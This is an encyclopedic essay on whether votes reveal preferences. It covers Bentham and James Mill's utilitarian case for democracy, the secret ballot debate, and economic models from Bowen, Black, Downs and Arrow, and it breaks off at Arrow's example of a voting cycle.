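# Voting as the revelation of preferences: utilitarian and economic models of democracy and their critics

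## What it means to say that a vote reveals a preference

Theorists disagree about what a vote expresses. One tradition treats a vote as a report of what the voter already wants and an election as a way of adding up these reports. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, call this "something of a received view" of democratic voting. The tradition has its roots in the British utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and James Mill, who judged institutions by the happiness they produce, and it reached its fullest form in twentieth-century economics. Critics reply that voters sometimes have reason to misstate what they want, and that campaigns, ballot papers, discussion and past decisions help to produce those wants.

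### Preference, interest and judgement

Much of the dispute is about whether a vote expresses a preference, an interest or a judgement. Kendall and Matsusaka (2025), in *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, imagine a ballot measure that would raise property taxes to pay for stronger levees, the banks that keep a river out of a town. Suppose a homeowner votes no. Her preference is how she ranks the options after weighing everything that matters to her, and perhaps she ranks the present levee and tax above a stronger levee and a higher tax. Her interest is whatever would in fact make her life go better, whether or not she wants it, so the measure may well be in her interest if her house stands on low ground. Her judgement is her opinion about which option is right or best for everyone. She may think, for example, that a higher levee would only push the floodwater onto the next town. No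 one can tell from her ballot alone which of these her vote expresses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, a person's ranking of one thing against another. A ranking made all things considered can take in other people's good, so a homeowner who votes for a levee out of concern for her neighbours is still voting her preference. A judgement differs from a preference because it can be wrong, not because it is unselfish. For Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a citizen who votes gives an opinion on what the common interest requires, a question that has a right answer. He concluded, in a line that heads Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, that if the vote goes against me, I was in error. That conclusion doesn't suit a contest between preferences, in which someone who wanted a lower tax can lose without having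 made a mistake.

Whether votes express judgments or preferences affects what counting them can achieve. The Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters answer the same question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time reach a correct majority about 65 percent of the time. Combining preferences has no such effect, because there is no independent fact for the majority to get right.

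Vote totals can also mislead when voters answer different questions, some voting for their own interests and others for what they believe is best for everyone. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff worked out a case in 1994, and Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) gives his figures. Option A is in the interests of 40 percent of voters, and option B is in the interests of the other 60 percent. Of the whole electorate, 80 percent believe that B is better for everyone and 20 percent believe that A is, with these beliefs spread evenly across both groups. If those who gain from A vote for their own interests and those who gain from B vote for what they believe is best for everyone, A receives the votes of the whole 40 percent plus a fifth of the 60 percent, and wins with 52 percent. The winning option serves a minority, and only a fifth of the electorate thinks it best for everyone, even though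 nobody has lied.

Wolff's numbers are contrived, but real electorates do seem to mix their reasons. Kendall and Matsusaka write a voter's payoff from a policy as the sum of two parts:

payoff = −(distance between the policy and the voter's ideal point)² + w × (common-good payoff)

The ideal point is the voter's ideology, a position on a left-to-right line. The common-good payoff moves every voter in the same direction, though voters have only imperfect information about it, and w is the weight each voter puts on it. If w is zero, the voter considers only how close a policy is to her own position, and if w is very large, she behaves like one of Condorcet's jurors. Using votes on 168 California ballot propositions between 1986 and 2020, the paper estimates that 74 percent of voters gave the common good substantial weight. The method looks for votes that move together in ways ideology does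 not explain. But a landslide might also mean only that one side of the question was ideologically extreme, so the estimate depends on the assumption that proposals tend to divide voters near the centre of the spectrum. The paper acknowledges that assumptions of this kind are untestable. The estimate also does not separate selfish voters from public-spirited ones, since an ideology is not the same as an interest.

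Voters' motives do not by themselves settle how their votes should be interpreted. In his doctoral thesis, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), Estlund distinguishes three questions: why people vote as they do, how they ought to vote, and how a theory of democracy should interpret a vote. A theory needs some answer to the third question before it can praise or criticise democracy. Estlund argues for interpreting votes as statements about the common interest, and against every version of the preference interpretation that he considers.

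### The model in four claims

The preference reading comes to four claims.

1. Each voter has a preference among the options before the vote.
2. The process (the campaign, the discussion, the ballot itself) leaves that preference unchanged.
3. The vote reports the preference.
4. The collective good is a function of the reports: a rule takes the votes as its input and returns the choice that is best for the group.

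Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, writes that social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's rankings into one, assumes that people come to politics with their preferences already given. It also assumes that neither the political process nor the range of options on offer changes those preferences. *Arrow and Democratic Practice* describes democracies as institutions that take preferences expressed as votes and derive policies from them.

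One can accept some of the claims and reject others. A voter can hold a settled preference and hide it, or honestly report a preference that she formed in the polling booth. The claim about the collective good differs in kind from the other three, which describe voters. Someone could agree that voters accurately report fixed preferences and still deny that a community ought to act on the combined result.

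A theorem about combining rankings cannot show that votes are preferences, because it holds whatever the rankings are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists votes, preferences, judgements and welfare as possible inputs to the theory.

"Classical-economic" is a loose name for this model. It refers to the standard economic assumption that tastes are given, not to a doctrine of Bentham's, since he and James Mill argued in terms of interests. The difference between interests and preferences matters because, as Ross Harrison points out in *Democracy* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), people may not know their interests and often give too little weight to the distant future. A method that takes their preferences as they are will then carry these mistakes into the result.

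### A park for three residents

Three residents of a street vote on whether to build a small park. After each resident's share of the cost is subtracted, the park is worth +40 dollars to a parent of young children, −15 to a night worker who sleeps through the day, and −20 to a man who keeps his van on the plot. The parent votes yes and the other two vote no, so the majority rejects the park even though the three values sum to +5. If the parent paid the night worker 16 dollars and the van owner 21, she would still gain 3 dollars, and all three would be better off with the park.

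Everyone in this story had a preference before the vote, kept it and reported it honestly. If the result is wrong, it is because a yes or no vote records the direction of a preference but not its intensity, meaning how strongly the person prefers one option to the other. The van owner would cast the same vote at −1 and at −1,000.

Economists mark this difference with two notions of utility, the number they assign to an option to represent a person's preferences. Ordinal utility gives only the order of the options, so any numbers that keep that order will do. With cardinal utility, the gaps between the numbers also carry information. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto favored using order alone, arguing that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built a cardinal scale from choices between gambles. Suppose a person ranks A above B and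 B above C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. Then B sits 70 percent of the way up from C to A on that person's scale.

The gambles measure gaps within one person's preferences, but the sum of +5 requires comparing gaps between people. Money supplies a common unit. However, Kreitner stresses in *Anti-preferences* that what people are willing to pay depends on what they are able to pay, which tilts such sums towards the rich. If the parent is wealthy and the van owner poor, her +40 may reflect a mild wish and his −20 a serious loss. The +5 is evidence that the park would do more good than harm only if a dollar matters about equally to all three people and their preferences are a fair guide to their interests. If both conditions hold, the example illustrates the worry Harrison raises for utilitarians, that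 equal votes let a weakly held majority view beat a strongly held minority one.

### Reading a preference off a choice

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so economists often infer it from what people choose. If a person picks X when Y was also available, they infer that she ranks X at least as high as Y. This inference is valid only if her choices are consistent, meaning that she does not pick X over Y from one menu and then Y over X from another that also offers both.

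In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, with no mention of the mind. Kreitner quotes a strict modern version from the game theorist Ken Binmore, on which a person prefers an option because she chooses it, not the other way round. Applied to elections, this definition would make every vote an accurate report of the voter's preference, so no voter could misreport anything. An argument about whether votes are accurate reports therefore has to use the older notion of a preference as a state of mind that helps to cause the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never fully adopted Samuelson's approach.

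If preferences are mental states, choices are only evidence of them. Kreitner describes the usual practice as relying on a double proxy, in which choices stand in for preferences and preferences stand in for welfare. Either proxy can fail. If a man steps into the road because he believes it is clear, and a car hits him, his choice does not show that he preferred to be hit. Similarly, if the night worker votes no because he wrongly thinks the park will have floodlights, his vote is poor evidence of how he ranks the park that the street would actually get.

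The more closely a notion of preference fits people's choices, the less well it tends to measure their welfare, and vice versa, because people's choices reflect their concern for others, their commitments and their ideas of justice as well as their own good. Fanciullo concludes in *On Sense and Preference* that "preference" has two senses, one closely tied to choice and the other to welfare.

A ballot is also weaker evidence of a preference than a purchase is. A shopper who picks tea gets tea, but a single vote almost never decides a large election, so a voter loses very little by using it to express an attitude rather than to bring about an outcome. Kendall and Matsusaka include this behavior, which political scientists call expressive voting, in their model for this reason.

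### Misreported preferences and shaped preferences

People often confuse the objection that votes misreport preferences with the objection that the political process creates them. Elster distinguishes these two objections to the preference model, and the park example shows why the distinction matters.

The first problem is that people may misreport their preferences. Suppose the council drops the yes-or-no vote, asks each resident to write down what the park is worth to them, and promises to build it if the total is above zero. If everyone answers honestly, the total is +5 and the park is built. The night worker can stop it by writing −100 instead of −15, even though his preference has not changed. Elster's general point is that expressing a preference is itself an action, presumably guided by the preference it is supposed to report, so people need a reason to be honest. In a majority vote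 between two options, the night worker has that reason, since a false vote could only help the side he opposes. The natural remedy is to achieve preference revelation through a rule under which honesty is always in each person's interest. Elster doubts that this can be done without drawbacks, because such rules are unattractive in other respects.

Suppose instead that the council opens the park for a trial summer. The night worker finds that he likes to eat breakfast there after his shift, and he now values the park at +10. A new vote goes two to one in favour, and the values sum to +30. Or suppose that the street has rejected the park so many times that the parent gives up and decides she never much cared for parks. Her +40 falls to +10, and the sum drops to −25. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, like that of the fox who calls the grapes sour because he cannot reach them. Everyone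 reports truthfully in both cases, so a rule that rewards honesty has nothing to correct. Whether the street should count the earlier preference or the later one remains an open question, which the model cannot settle because its function takes whatever values people report.

A fixed preference, which economists call exogenous, exists before the decision process and does not change because of it. The night worker's new liking for the park is a shaped, or endogenous, preference because the process or its results partly caused it. In an extreme case, a person has no preference before being asked. Some psychologists hold that people construct many of their overall preferences when asked, partly in response to how the question is put.

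Defenders of fixed preferences can reply, as the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977, that much of what looks like a change of taste, including addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising, may be a stable taste responding to new information, prices or income. The night worker may always have liked a quiet place to eat and learned only that summer that the park was one. This is plausible, but it defends only the stability of his underlying taste, which the ballot did not ask about. The ballot asked about the park, and his ranking of park and no park reversed because of something the council did. The reply fits the parent less well, because she has learned that she will not get a park but nothing new about parks themselves.

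Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting votes. If the parent votes no next year, she may be concealing what she wants, or she may have stopped wanting it. Statistics on whole electorates are similarly ambiguous. Voters tend to choose the party that shares their positions, but this does not show that their preferences are fixed, because, as Lovett notes in *Voter Motivation*, people often take their positions from the party they already meant to vote for. Researchers have to interview the same people more than once to find out whether the position or the choice of party came first.

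## Bentham and James Mill: voting as the people's statement of their interests

James Mill made a brief utilitarian case for democracy in "Government", an 1820 essay for a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He had met Bentham in 1808 and become a valuable ally. Only a small part of the population could vote at the time, and patrons sold seats in the House of Commons or gave them to friends. Bentham and Mill wanted to stop the people in power from living at everyone else's expense. They proposed giving the vote to the people who bore that expense, and expected them to use it to state their interests.

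### James Mill's deduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *James Mill* describes the essay as a concise deduction from a few claims about human nature. The argument has six steps.

1. Government exists to make the whole community as happy as possible, and the community's happiness consists of the happiness of its members.
2. Everyone seeks pleasure and avoids pain. Most of the means of happiness come from labour, and labour is painful, so anyone who can live off other people's labour will do so.
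3. Rulers are no different. A king with nothing to check him will exploit his subjects, and an aristocracy will exploit the common people.
4. The people cannot solve the problem by governing directly, because every hour they spend on public business is an hour away from productive work.
5. They must therefore choose representatives, who will feel the same temptation as kings. If terms are short and elections frequent, a representative who robs the public will soon lose his seat and have to live under the laws he made. His interest then coincides with that of his electors, a condition that Mill calls an "identity of interests".
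6. The electors must in turn share the interest of the whole community. Otherwise they and their representatives could join forces against everyone who has no vote.

So far Mill has shown, at most, that voters have a motive and the power to remove a bad ruler. They must also be able to tell a bad ruler from a good one. Mill therefore insists that each person is the best judge, and perhaps the only judge, of his own interests. He also holds that the public interest is the sum of individual interests, excluding those that people can serve only by harming the public. It follows that a wider electorate gives a fuller account of the public interest.

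Without the premise that voters judge their own interests correctly, the argument fails even if elections work perfectly. Suppose most voters in a town believe that a tax on imported grain keeps their wages up, when it only makes their bread more expensive. A representative who fears losing his seat will vote for the tax, because frequent elections make him follow the voters' opinion of their interest, even when that opinion is mistaken.

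Mill also needed the premise against his Whig opponents, the moderate reformers of the day. Whigs such as Edmund Burke had defended "virtual representation", the idea that members elected by a few can look after the interests of the many. A well-chosen guardian may be enough if other people can judge my interest as well as I can, but otherwise I need a vote.

Mill did not claim that voters were infallible. In *Government* he argues that if power must go to people incapable of using it well, it should go to those with an interest in good government rather than those with an interest in bad. He thought knowledge could cure a mistake about one's own interest, whereas a ruler with unchecked power would go on exploiting people however much he knew. This comparative claim is much easier to accept than the claim that each person judges best, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It favours a broad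 electorate over an aristocracy, but it gives no reason to think that any particular election produced the right result.

Mill also expected labourers to take political advice from the "middle rank", educated and public-spirited people. This can fit with the idea that everyone judges his own interests best, though the two seem to conflict. A labourer may know better than anyone that he is hungry but still have to ask why bread is expensive. His vote would then reflect both his own experience and someone else's theory of what caused it.

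The essay's treatment of women is harder to defend. Mill wrote that the law could deny the vote to anyone whose interests were "indisputably included" in another person's (the passage is reprinted in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*). He applied this to children and to almost all women, whose interests he thought were included in those of their fathers or husbands. In public he advocated votes only for male heads of household over forty. The Irish socialist William Thompson replied in 1825 that Mill's own premises led to the widest possible franchise. Thompson argued that a man could speak for his wife only if he knew her interests as well as she did and would not abuse unchecked power over her, and that Mill had denied that people in general met either condition. Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, later called the paragraph about women the worst his father ever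 wrote.

### Bentham on sinister interest and the suffrage

Philip Schofield's *Utility and Democracy* (2006) traces Bentham's support for democracy to the idea of "sinister interest", which emerged in his thought in about 1804. A sinister interest is one that a person or group can serve only at the expense of the community. Bentham at first thought English law was irrational because lawmakers lacked knowledge and judgement. He later concluded that lawyers profited from the confusion, and by 1809 that members of Parliament profited too and protected the lawyers in return for their support. If he was right, better advice would not produce better laws, because the lawmakers who received it gained from the bad ones.

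Bentham published his remedy in 1817 as *Plan of Parliamentary Reform*, which joins a question-and-answer "Catechism" from 1809 to a longer and angrier introduction. He calls the king the "Corruptor-General", a name the printer reduced to its initials for fear of prosecution. Bentham argues that the king controls offices, pensions and peerages, which Members of Parliament want, so they vote as he wishes and the public pays. He admits that rulers and subjects share some interests, but compares them to a mail-coach contractor and his horses, since the contractor feeds the horses as long as they can work but may still work them to death.

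Most of the *Plan* is about giving members of Parliament different motives. Under it, ministers could speak in the Commons but not vote. With annual elections, the king could rely on a bought member for only one year instead of seven. Members might also have to leave a deposit with the clerk and earn it back by attending.

Bentham's argument for a wide suffrage starts from the fact that everyone can feel pleasure and pain. One person's happiness is therefore as much a part of the general happiness as anyone else's, and a government should consider every interest even when it cannot satisfy them all. If it is right for one person to have a vote, it is right for everyone, unless there is a specific reason to exclude a group, such as infants. Bentham called this "virtual universality". In the "Catechism" he had limited the vote to people who paid certain taxes and could read, but by 1817 he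 had widened it.

Bentham's position on votes for women shifted with his audience. The "Catechism" suggests that women could vote for Parliament as safely as they already voted for the directors of the East India Company. He dismissed their exclusion as prejudice and objected when James Mill defended it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* reports that he argued in public that women should wait until all men had the vote.

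James Mill and Bentham see somewhat different purposes for the vote. Mill deduces that it restrains rulers, and that an electorate smaller than the whole population is enough if its interest matches everyone's. Bentham argues that each person has a claim to be counted, which is closer to the later idea of a vote as one entry in a sum. However, giving everyone an equal vote does not solve the problem of intensity raised by the park vote.

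Bentham spent much of his last decade on a *Constitutional Code*, and only the first of its three volumes appeared in his lifetime. The *Plan* had left the monarchy and the peerage in place, whereas the *Code* is openly republican. It gives electors the power to choose and dismiss the legislature, which Bentham calls the constitutive power, but not the power to make laws. Voters under the *Code* therefore judge a person, and only indirectly state what they want done.

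### Two defences of the secret ballot

British voters in Bentham's time declared their choices openly, and he thought no reform would work until they could vote in secret. He called a vote genuine if it followed the voter's own judgement, and spurious if it followed someone else's will because the voter hoped for a reward or feared a punishment. Opponents said people voting in secret would take bribes and choose the less worthy candidate. Bentham replied that open voting made tenants vote against their consciences, and that nobody would pay for a vote if they couldn't check how the voter had cast it.

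Tom Theuns (2017), in *Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and the Secret Ballot*, separates two arguments for secrecy that are often confused in this debate. The first is that secrecy protects voters from intimidation. The second, which he calls Benthamite, concerns preference aggregation, and holds that secrecy makes the count an accurate report of what voters want. A tenant who votes as his landlord orders illustrates both problems, because he is threatened and his vote makes the count inaccurate. But each problem can occur without the other. If the tenant defies his landlord and loses his farm, he is seriously harmed but the count is still accurate. If he sells his vote for a few shillings, which Bentham admitted would have been enough to buy his own, nobody has threatened him and he may be delighted with the bargain, but the count is wrong.

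George Grote, a historian and Member of Parliament from Bentham and Mill's circle, pressed the case for the secret ballot in Parliament. He had published *The Essentials of Parliamentary Reform* in 1831 at James Mill's request. The Reform Act of 1832 then extended the franchise but left voting open, and in 1833 Grote moved that electors should vote by ballot. *Election by Ballot*, in Hansard's record of parliamentary debates, contains his speech. The speech follows a petition from Gloucester, which complained that rich customers had threatened to take their business away from shopkeepers who voted against their wishes.

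Grote asked members to imagine a clause in the Reform Act that split the electorate in two, with one class free to choose and the other legally bound to vote as a landlord or employer directed. Every party would have denounced it. Yet a landlord who could evict his tenants already had that power, and eviction was a worse penalty than any fine Parliament would have written into law. Grote estimated that about half of voters could not vote freely. He was a campaigner and offered no count to support this figure, but the Gloucester petition shows that he did not invent the complaint. He also pointed out that some people avoided the danger by staying off the register, so intimidation distorted the result even where it produced no false votes.

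He used both defences of secrecy, arguing that forced votes degraded the voter and also defeated the purpose of an election, because nobody could learn from them whom the people trusted. In a speech of 1837, again in Hansard, he combined the aims of protecting the individual from "seduction or coercion" and protecting the nation from fraud "in collecting the aggregate sentiments of the electoral body".

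Opponents objected that secrecy encouraged lying, since a tenant could promise his vote to his landlord and then break the promise. Grote answered that a tenant would want to break it only if he had made it against his conscience. Such a man would deceive someone either way, Grote argued, and it was worse to deceive the country at the poll than to deceive a landlord who had extorted the promise. This argument works well for forced promises but less well for a voter who promised freely and then changed his mind. Grote ruled out that case by assuming that a voter who promised freely would be glad to keep his word.

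In this reply Grote compared the voter to a juror and a witness, who break a public trust if they speak falsely. A juror reports a judgement, not a wish or a personal interest. Grote was defending voters' right to state their convictions, whereas James Mill's deduction depends on voters stating their interests. A secret ballot protects either kind of statement equally well, so its campaigners never had to settle which one a vote expressed.

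### Whether Bentham took preferences as fixed

A common view is that Bentham assumed voters arrive with their preferences already formed, and this is partly true. He believed that everyone pursues pleasure and avoids pain, and no election campaign will change that. His definition of a genuine vote also assumes that the voter has his own judgement for the ballot to record.

But Bentham did not think people's opinions about candidates and laws were fixed, or ought to be. The *Plan* contrasts the influence "of understanding on understanding", which Bentham calls the only honest kind, with the influence of will over will. A minister influences members honestly when he changes their minds with a good argument, but not when he changes their votes by promising a pension. This is why Bentham wanted ministers to keep their right to speak in the Commons but lose their votes.

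Bentham relied on publicity for the same reason. Full reports of debates would let constituents judge their member by what he said and how he voted, and would expose the rhetorical tricks of the House to people with time to examine them. He called the public in this role the "Public Opinion Tribunal", an imaginary court made up of everyone who discusses what officials do, whose only penalty is a bad reputation. In *Securities against misrule and other constitutional writings for Tripoli and Greece*, which editors published from his papers in 1990, he proposed to introduce such scrutiny in Tripoli, a monarchy where it might restrain a ruler who would never face an election.

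He also thought that rulers manufactured opinion. A government that serves a sinister interest depends on "corruption and delusion", he writes in the second volume of *The Works of Jeremy Bentham*. His *Book of Fallacies* (1824) catalogues the bad arguments that politicians use to block reform, and his essays in *First Principles Preparatory to Constitutional Code* discuss the delusive effect of religion and titles of honour. The secret ballot is useless against delusion, because a voter who is dazzled by a lord's title will support him just as sincerely in secret, and the count will record that opinion accurately. Bentham looked to a free press and education to counter delusion, and he supported the founding of University College London.

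James Mill went further, believing that experience forms a person's whole character by linking ideas with pleasures and pains. In his *Essay on Education* he counts political institutions among the influences that educate people, and he calls political education the keystone of the arch. If he is right, a government partly determines what its citizens come to enjoy and admire, and when they later vote, they judge it by preferences it helped to shape.

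Recent scholarship does not support the simple version of the claim about Bentham. Schofield organises his account of Bentham's politics around sinister interest and the means of checking it, notably publicity and the competence of officials. Theuns attributes a preference-aggregation argument to Bentham, but only as a defence of the secret ballot, which concerns the moment of voting. Both accounts can be right, because Bentham wanted an accurate count but also wanted argument and information to change people's minds before they voted. In terms of the four-claim model, he wanted votes to be honest reports but rejected the idea that the political process leaves opinions unchanged.

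### Macaulay's attack

Thomas Babington Macaulay, a 28-year-old Whig, published the best-known criticism of "Government" in the *Edinburgh Review* of March 1829. He objected mainly to Mill's method of deriving a constitution from a law of human nature, because he thought that people learn about politics from history and experience.

He also attacked the law that people always act from self-interest. If a person's interest means whatever he chooses to pursue, the law is true by definition and can't be used to predict what kings will do, since a king might choose to pursue the good of his subjects. If it means something definite, such as wealth and power, the law is false, because people also act from affection, habit and a wish to be well thought of. Mill needs the definite version to show that unchecked rulers will plunder.

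Macaulay then argued that Mill's premises undermine his conclusion. If people with power always use it to take what belongs to others, a poor majority with the vote will plunder the rich. Mill's sixth step requires the electors to share the interest of the whole community, but even a universal electorate divides into majorities and minorities, and a majority can have a sinister interest of its own. Mill could answer that insecure property would eventually leave nearly everyone poorer. That may well be true, but it would restrain voters only if they saw it, so the argument again depends on how well people judge their interests.

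Mill replied in *A Fragment on Mackintosh* (1835), an answer to Sir James Mackintosh, another Whig, who had borrowed Macaulay's criticisms. Mill was pleased to answer both men at once. He repeated that all men act mainly, if not exclusively, from self-interest, and that good government therefore depends on making the representatives' interests identical with the people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reply as full of vitriol and doubts that it refutes anything. John Stuart Mill thought his father should have said that he was arguing for parliamentary reform, not writing a scientific treatise. James Mill could hardly have said so, because he believed only a scientific theory of politics could show which reforms would work.

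Mill could have better defended the law of self-interest as a precaution. David Hume had advised anyone designing a constitution to suppose every man a knave, even though not every man is one. Examples of kindly kings do not refute a precaution of this kind. But it covers only the rulers, and Mill's argument also depends on the optimistic assumption that voters will recognise their interests and vote for them.

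### John Stuart Mill and the vote as a trust

John Stuart Mill supported the secret ballot as a young man but later opposed it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he grants that secrecy is justifiable in many cases but treats these as exceptions in politics. He argues that a vote is a trust, not a right. If it belonged to the voter for his own benefit, nobody could blame him for selling it. Because a vote gives the voter power over others, he has a duty to use it for the public good, according to his best judgement, as if the result depended on him alone. The voter should perform this duty, like any other public duty, where the public can see and criticise it.

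This changes what counts as an accurate vote. James Mill's system needed voters to consult their own interests, but his son John Stuart Mill thought that a voter who did so was misusing a power he held on behalf of others. He believed that landlords had lost much of their hold over voters by the 1860s, and that voters' own selfishness, which he thought secrecy encouraged, had become the greater danger.

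His case depends on his prediction that publicity will make people vote more conscientiously. A speaker in an earlier Commons debate, recorded in Hansard's *The Ballot*, had already given a reason to doubt this. In a contested election, the onlookers are partisans who want votes for their own side, whether or not those votes are sincere. The critical public that is supposed to keep the voter honest may in practice be his landlord, his customers and his party. Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit, who revived the case for open voting in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), defend it only on the condition that it does not bring back bribery and intimidation.

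Annabelle Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, objects to the idea of the trust itself. She argues that it depends on a division between public and private that is too sharp to fit the different powers and responsibilities democracies give to voters and representatives, and that it leaves too little room for legitimate differences of belief and interest among voters. A member of Parliament helps make laws for everyone and has asked for the job, so the public can reasonably demand an account of each vote. A citizen has one vote among very many and did not apply for it. Having to justify it to anyone who asked would most burden people with unpopular views. Lever concludes that secrecy is more than a precaution against bribery and threats, because privacy is central to democratic citizenship.

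Unlike the argument from intimidation, her argument supports the secret ballot even in a country where nobody would punish or buy votes. It does not refute everything John Stuart Mill said, since a voter may owe the public a conscientious judgement without having to show her ballot, just as jurors must decide honestly but deliberate in private. His argument is more persuasive when voters decide for people who have no vote, as they did in 1861, because those people can influence the result only by watching and criticising. Theuns suggests that the idea of a trust may still be useful in debates about who ought to belong to the electorate.

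### Macpherson's "protective democracy"

The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson gave the most influential modern reading of Bentham and James Mill in *The Life and Times of Liberal Democracy* (1977). He called their theory "protective democracy". In his view, they took their picture of human beings from a market society, in which everyone competes without limit for private gain, and then asked what government such people would need. The government had to protect property and contracts, and the vote was simply a device for citizens to protect themselves from the government. Macpherson found no hope in their theory that taking part in politics would improve anyone, a hope he credited to John Stuart Mill.

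Much of "Government" fits this description. For Mill, the state exists to stop people from seizing the fruits of one another's labour, and he rejects direct democracy because it would take up working time. The historian John Dinwiddy, whose account Schofield discusses, thought that the example of the United States helped win Bentham over, because popular government there had left property secure.

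Macpherson's description of the citizen is less convincing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill imagined a society of active citizens who were always on guard against their rulers, and he valued education more highly than almost any other political thinker did. The encyclopedia also rejects the related charge that he spoke for the middle class, since membership of his "middle rank" depended on knowledge and public spirit, and it included the tailor Francis Place as well as wealthy men. Macpherson could reply that a citizen on guard is still only protecting himself, which is a fair point about what Mill wanted the vote to achieve. But Mill thought education could do almost anything, so he did not believe that people must always be as they are in market society.

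## Economic models: what majority votes show when preferences are given

Bentham and James Mill judged governments by total happiness, which they had no way to calculate. Many twentieth-century economists doubted that anyone could add one person's happiness to another's. These economists could still work out what a majority would choose if every voter had a settled preference and voted for it, and when that choice would also produce the greatest total happiness.

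### The median voter

Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, studied how a community could use votes to decide how much to spend on shared goods. Suppose five residents split the cost of lighting their street equally. They want each household to pay 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150 dollars a year respectively, and each resident prefers amounts closer to their own figure. They vote on the amounts two at a time. Thirty dollars beats any higher amount because the residents who want 10, 20 and 30 vote for it, and it beats any lower amount with the votes of those who want 30, 40 and 150. The majority settles on 30, the median, although the mean is 50. The result would still be 30 if the fifth resident wanted 45 dollars or 4,500.

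The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the general result in 1948. It applies when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged on one line, the same for all voters, so that each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. If the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

Whether 30 is also the best amount depends on what the residents would gain from more light. Suppose each resident values the next dollar per household at exactly one dollar when spending is at their favourite amount, and this value falls by one cent with each further dollar. At 30, the five residents value the next dollar at 0.80, 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 and 2.20. These values add up to 6 dollars, while the extra light would cost the street only 5. The total falls to 5 when spending reaches 50. Moving from 30 to 50 would give the fifth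 resident a net gain of 22 dollars and cost the first three 12 dollars between them, while the fourth would break even. The fifth could compensate the losers and keep 10 dollars, but unless she does, they will outvote her.

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when nobody can gain without someone else losing. With equal tax shares, the median voter stops supporting higher spending when her own value for the next dollar falls to her share of the cost. Efficiency requires the average value to equal that share, so the median amount is efficient only if the median voter's value for the last dollar equals the mean. Cesi (2022) derives this condition in lectures on public economics. Bowen's theorem gives one case in which it holds, where voters pay equal taxes and their values lie symmetrically around the median. If the fifth resident wanted 50 dollars instead of 150, the median and the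 mean would both be 30.

The example also depends on how quickly the residents' values fall as the amount moves away from their favourite. If each resident's loss were the distance in dollars between the actual amount and their favourite, the five losses would total 160 at the median and 200 at the mean, so the median, 30, would be the better choice. Under that assumption everyone cares equally about each dollar of change, so majority voting selects the same amount as adding up gains and losses.

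Bergstrom (1981), in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, points out that Bowen's symmetry can fail even when everyone has identical preferences and pays the same tax, because a few rich residents who want more because they can afford it can pull the mean above the median. Bergstrom proposes making taxes depend on income and other visible characteristics, so that the majority's choice becomes efficient in some kinds of society. On the street, the five residents would all want 50 if they paid 60, 70, 80 and 90 cents and 2 dollars towards each extra 5 dollars of light. But to set these charges, the council would need to know how much each resident values the extra light, and residents who understood this would have a reason to understate it.

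### Downs on parties and tastes

Most voters choose between parties, not amounts. Anthony Downs extended the economic approach to parties in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In his model, parties adopt policies to win office, much as firms make products to earn a profit. *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock 1962) describes maximising votes as taking the place that maximising utility has in a market. Downs borrowed the idea of competition for votes from Joseph Schumpeter, who did not share Downs's confidence that voters have wants of their own.

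If most voters sit near the middle of a left-to-right line, two parties will move towards the median voter, because a party that stays further out loses votes near the middle to its rival. Downs did not expect this where opinion clusters at two distant points, because a party that moved to the centre might lose supporters at its own end who would rather stay at home than vote for it.

Downs holds each citizen's idea of a good society fixed. Information can change only the citizen's beliefs about which policies would bring that society about and what each party has done or would do. Suppose a voter wants more people in work and supports a tariff because she thinks it protects jobs. If she learns that the tariff is closing factories that need imported steel, she may switch parties without changing what she wants from government. Downs thought it reasonable to assume that tastes stay fixed over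 short periods without a war or other upheaval, but he accepted that they can change greatly over longer ones.

His assumption is therefore weaker than the claim that the political process leaves preferences unchanged. The voter's ranking of the tariff and free trade did change, perhaps because of a campaign, and her new vote may rest on poor information. Downs argued that because a single vote so rarely matters, most people have little reason to study policy and will rely on party labels and on facts that others have selected to persuade them.

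### Arrow's assumption and his theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow assumed more than Downs did. In a passage from *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) quoted on the site Quotewise, he takes individual values "as data" and assumes that the way a group makes its decision cannot change them. He calls this the standard view in economics, but notes that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had considered it unrealistic. If the method of choice does affect people's values, he adds, it becomes much harder to learn "what is meant by one method's being preferable to another". Suppose residents would come to want a park if they voted on it in an open meeting, but not if they voted by post. Each method would then satisfy the preferences it helped to produce, so comparing the methods would require some other standard.

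In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow treats voters' values as fixed and starts from a problem that Condorcet found in 1785. In Arrow's example, three voters choose among disarmament, a cold war and a hot war.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disarmament | Cold war | Hot war |
| 2 | Cold war | Hot war | Disarmament |
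| 3 | Hot war | Disarmament | Cold war |

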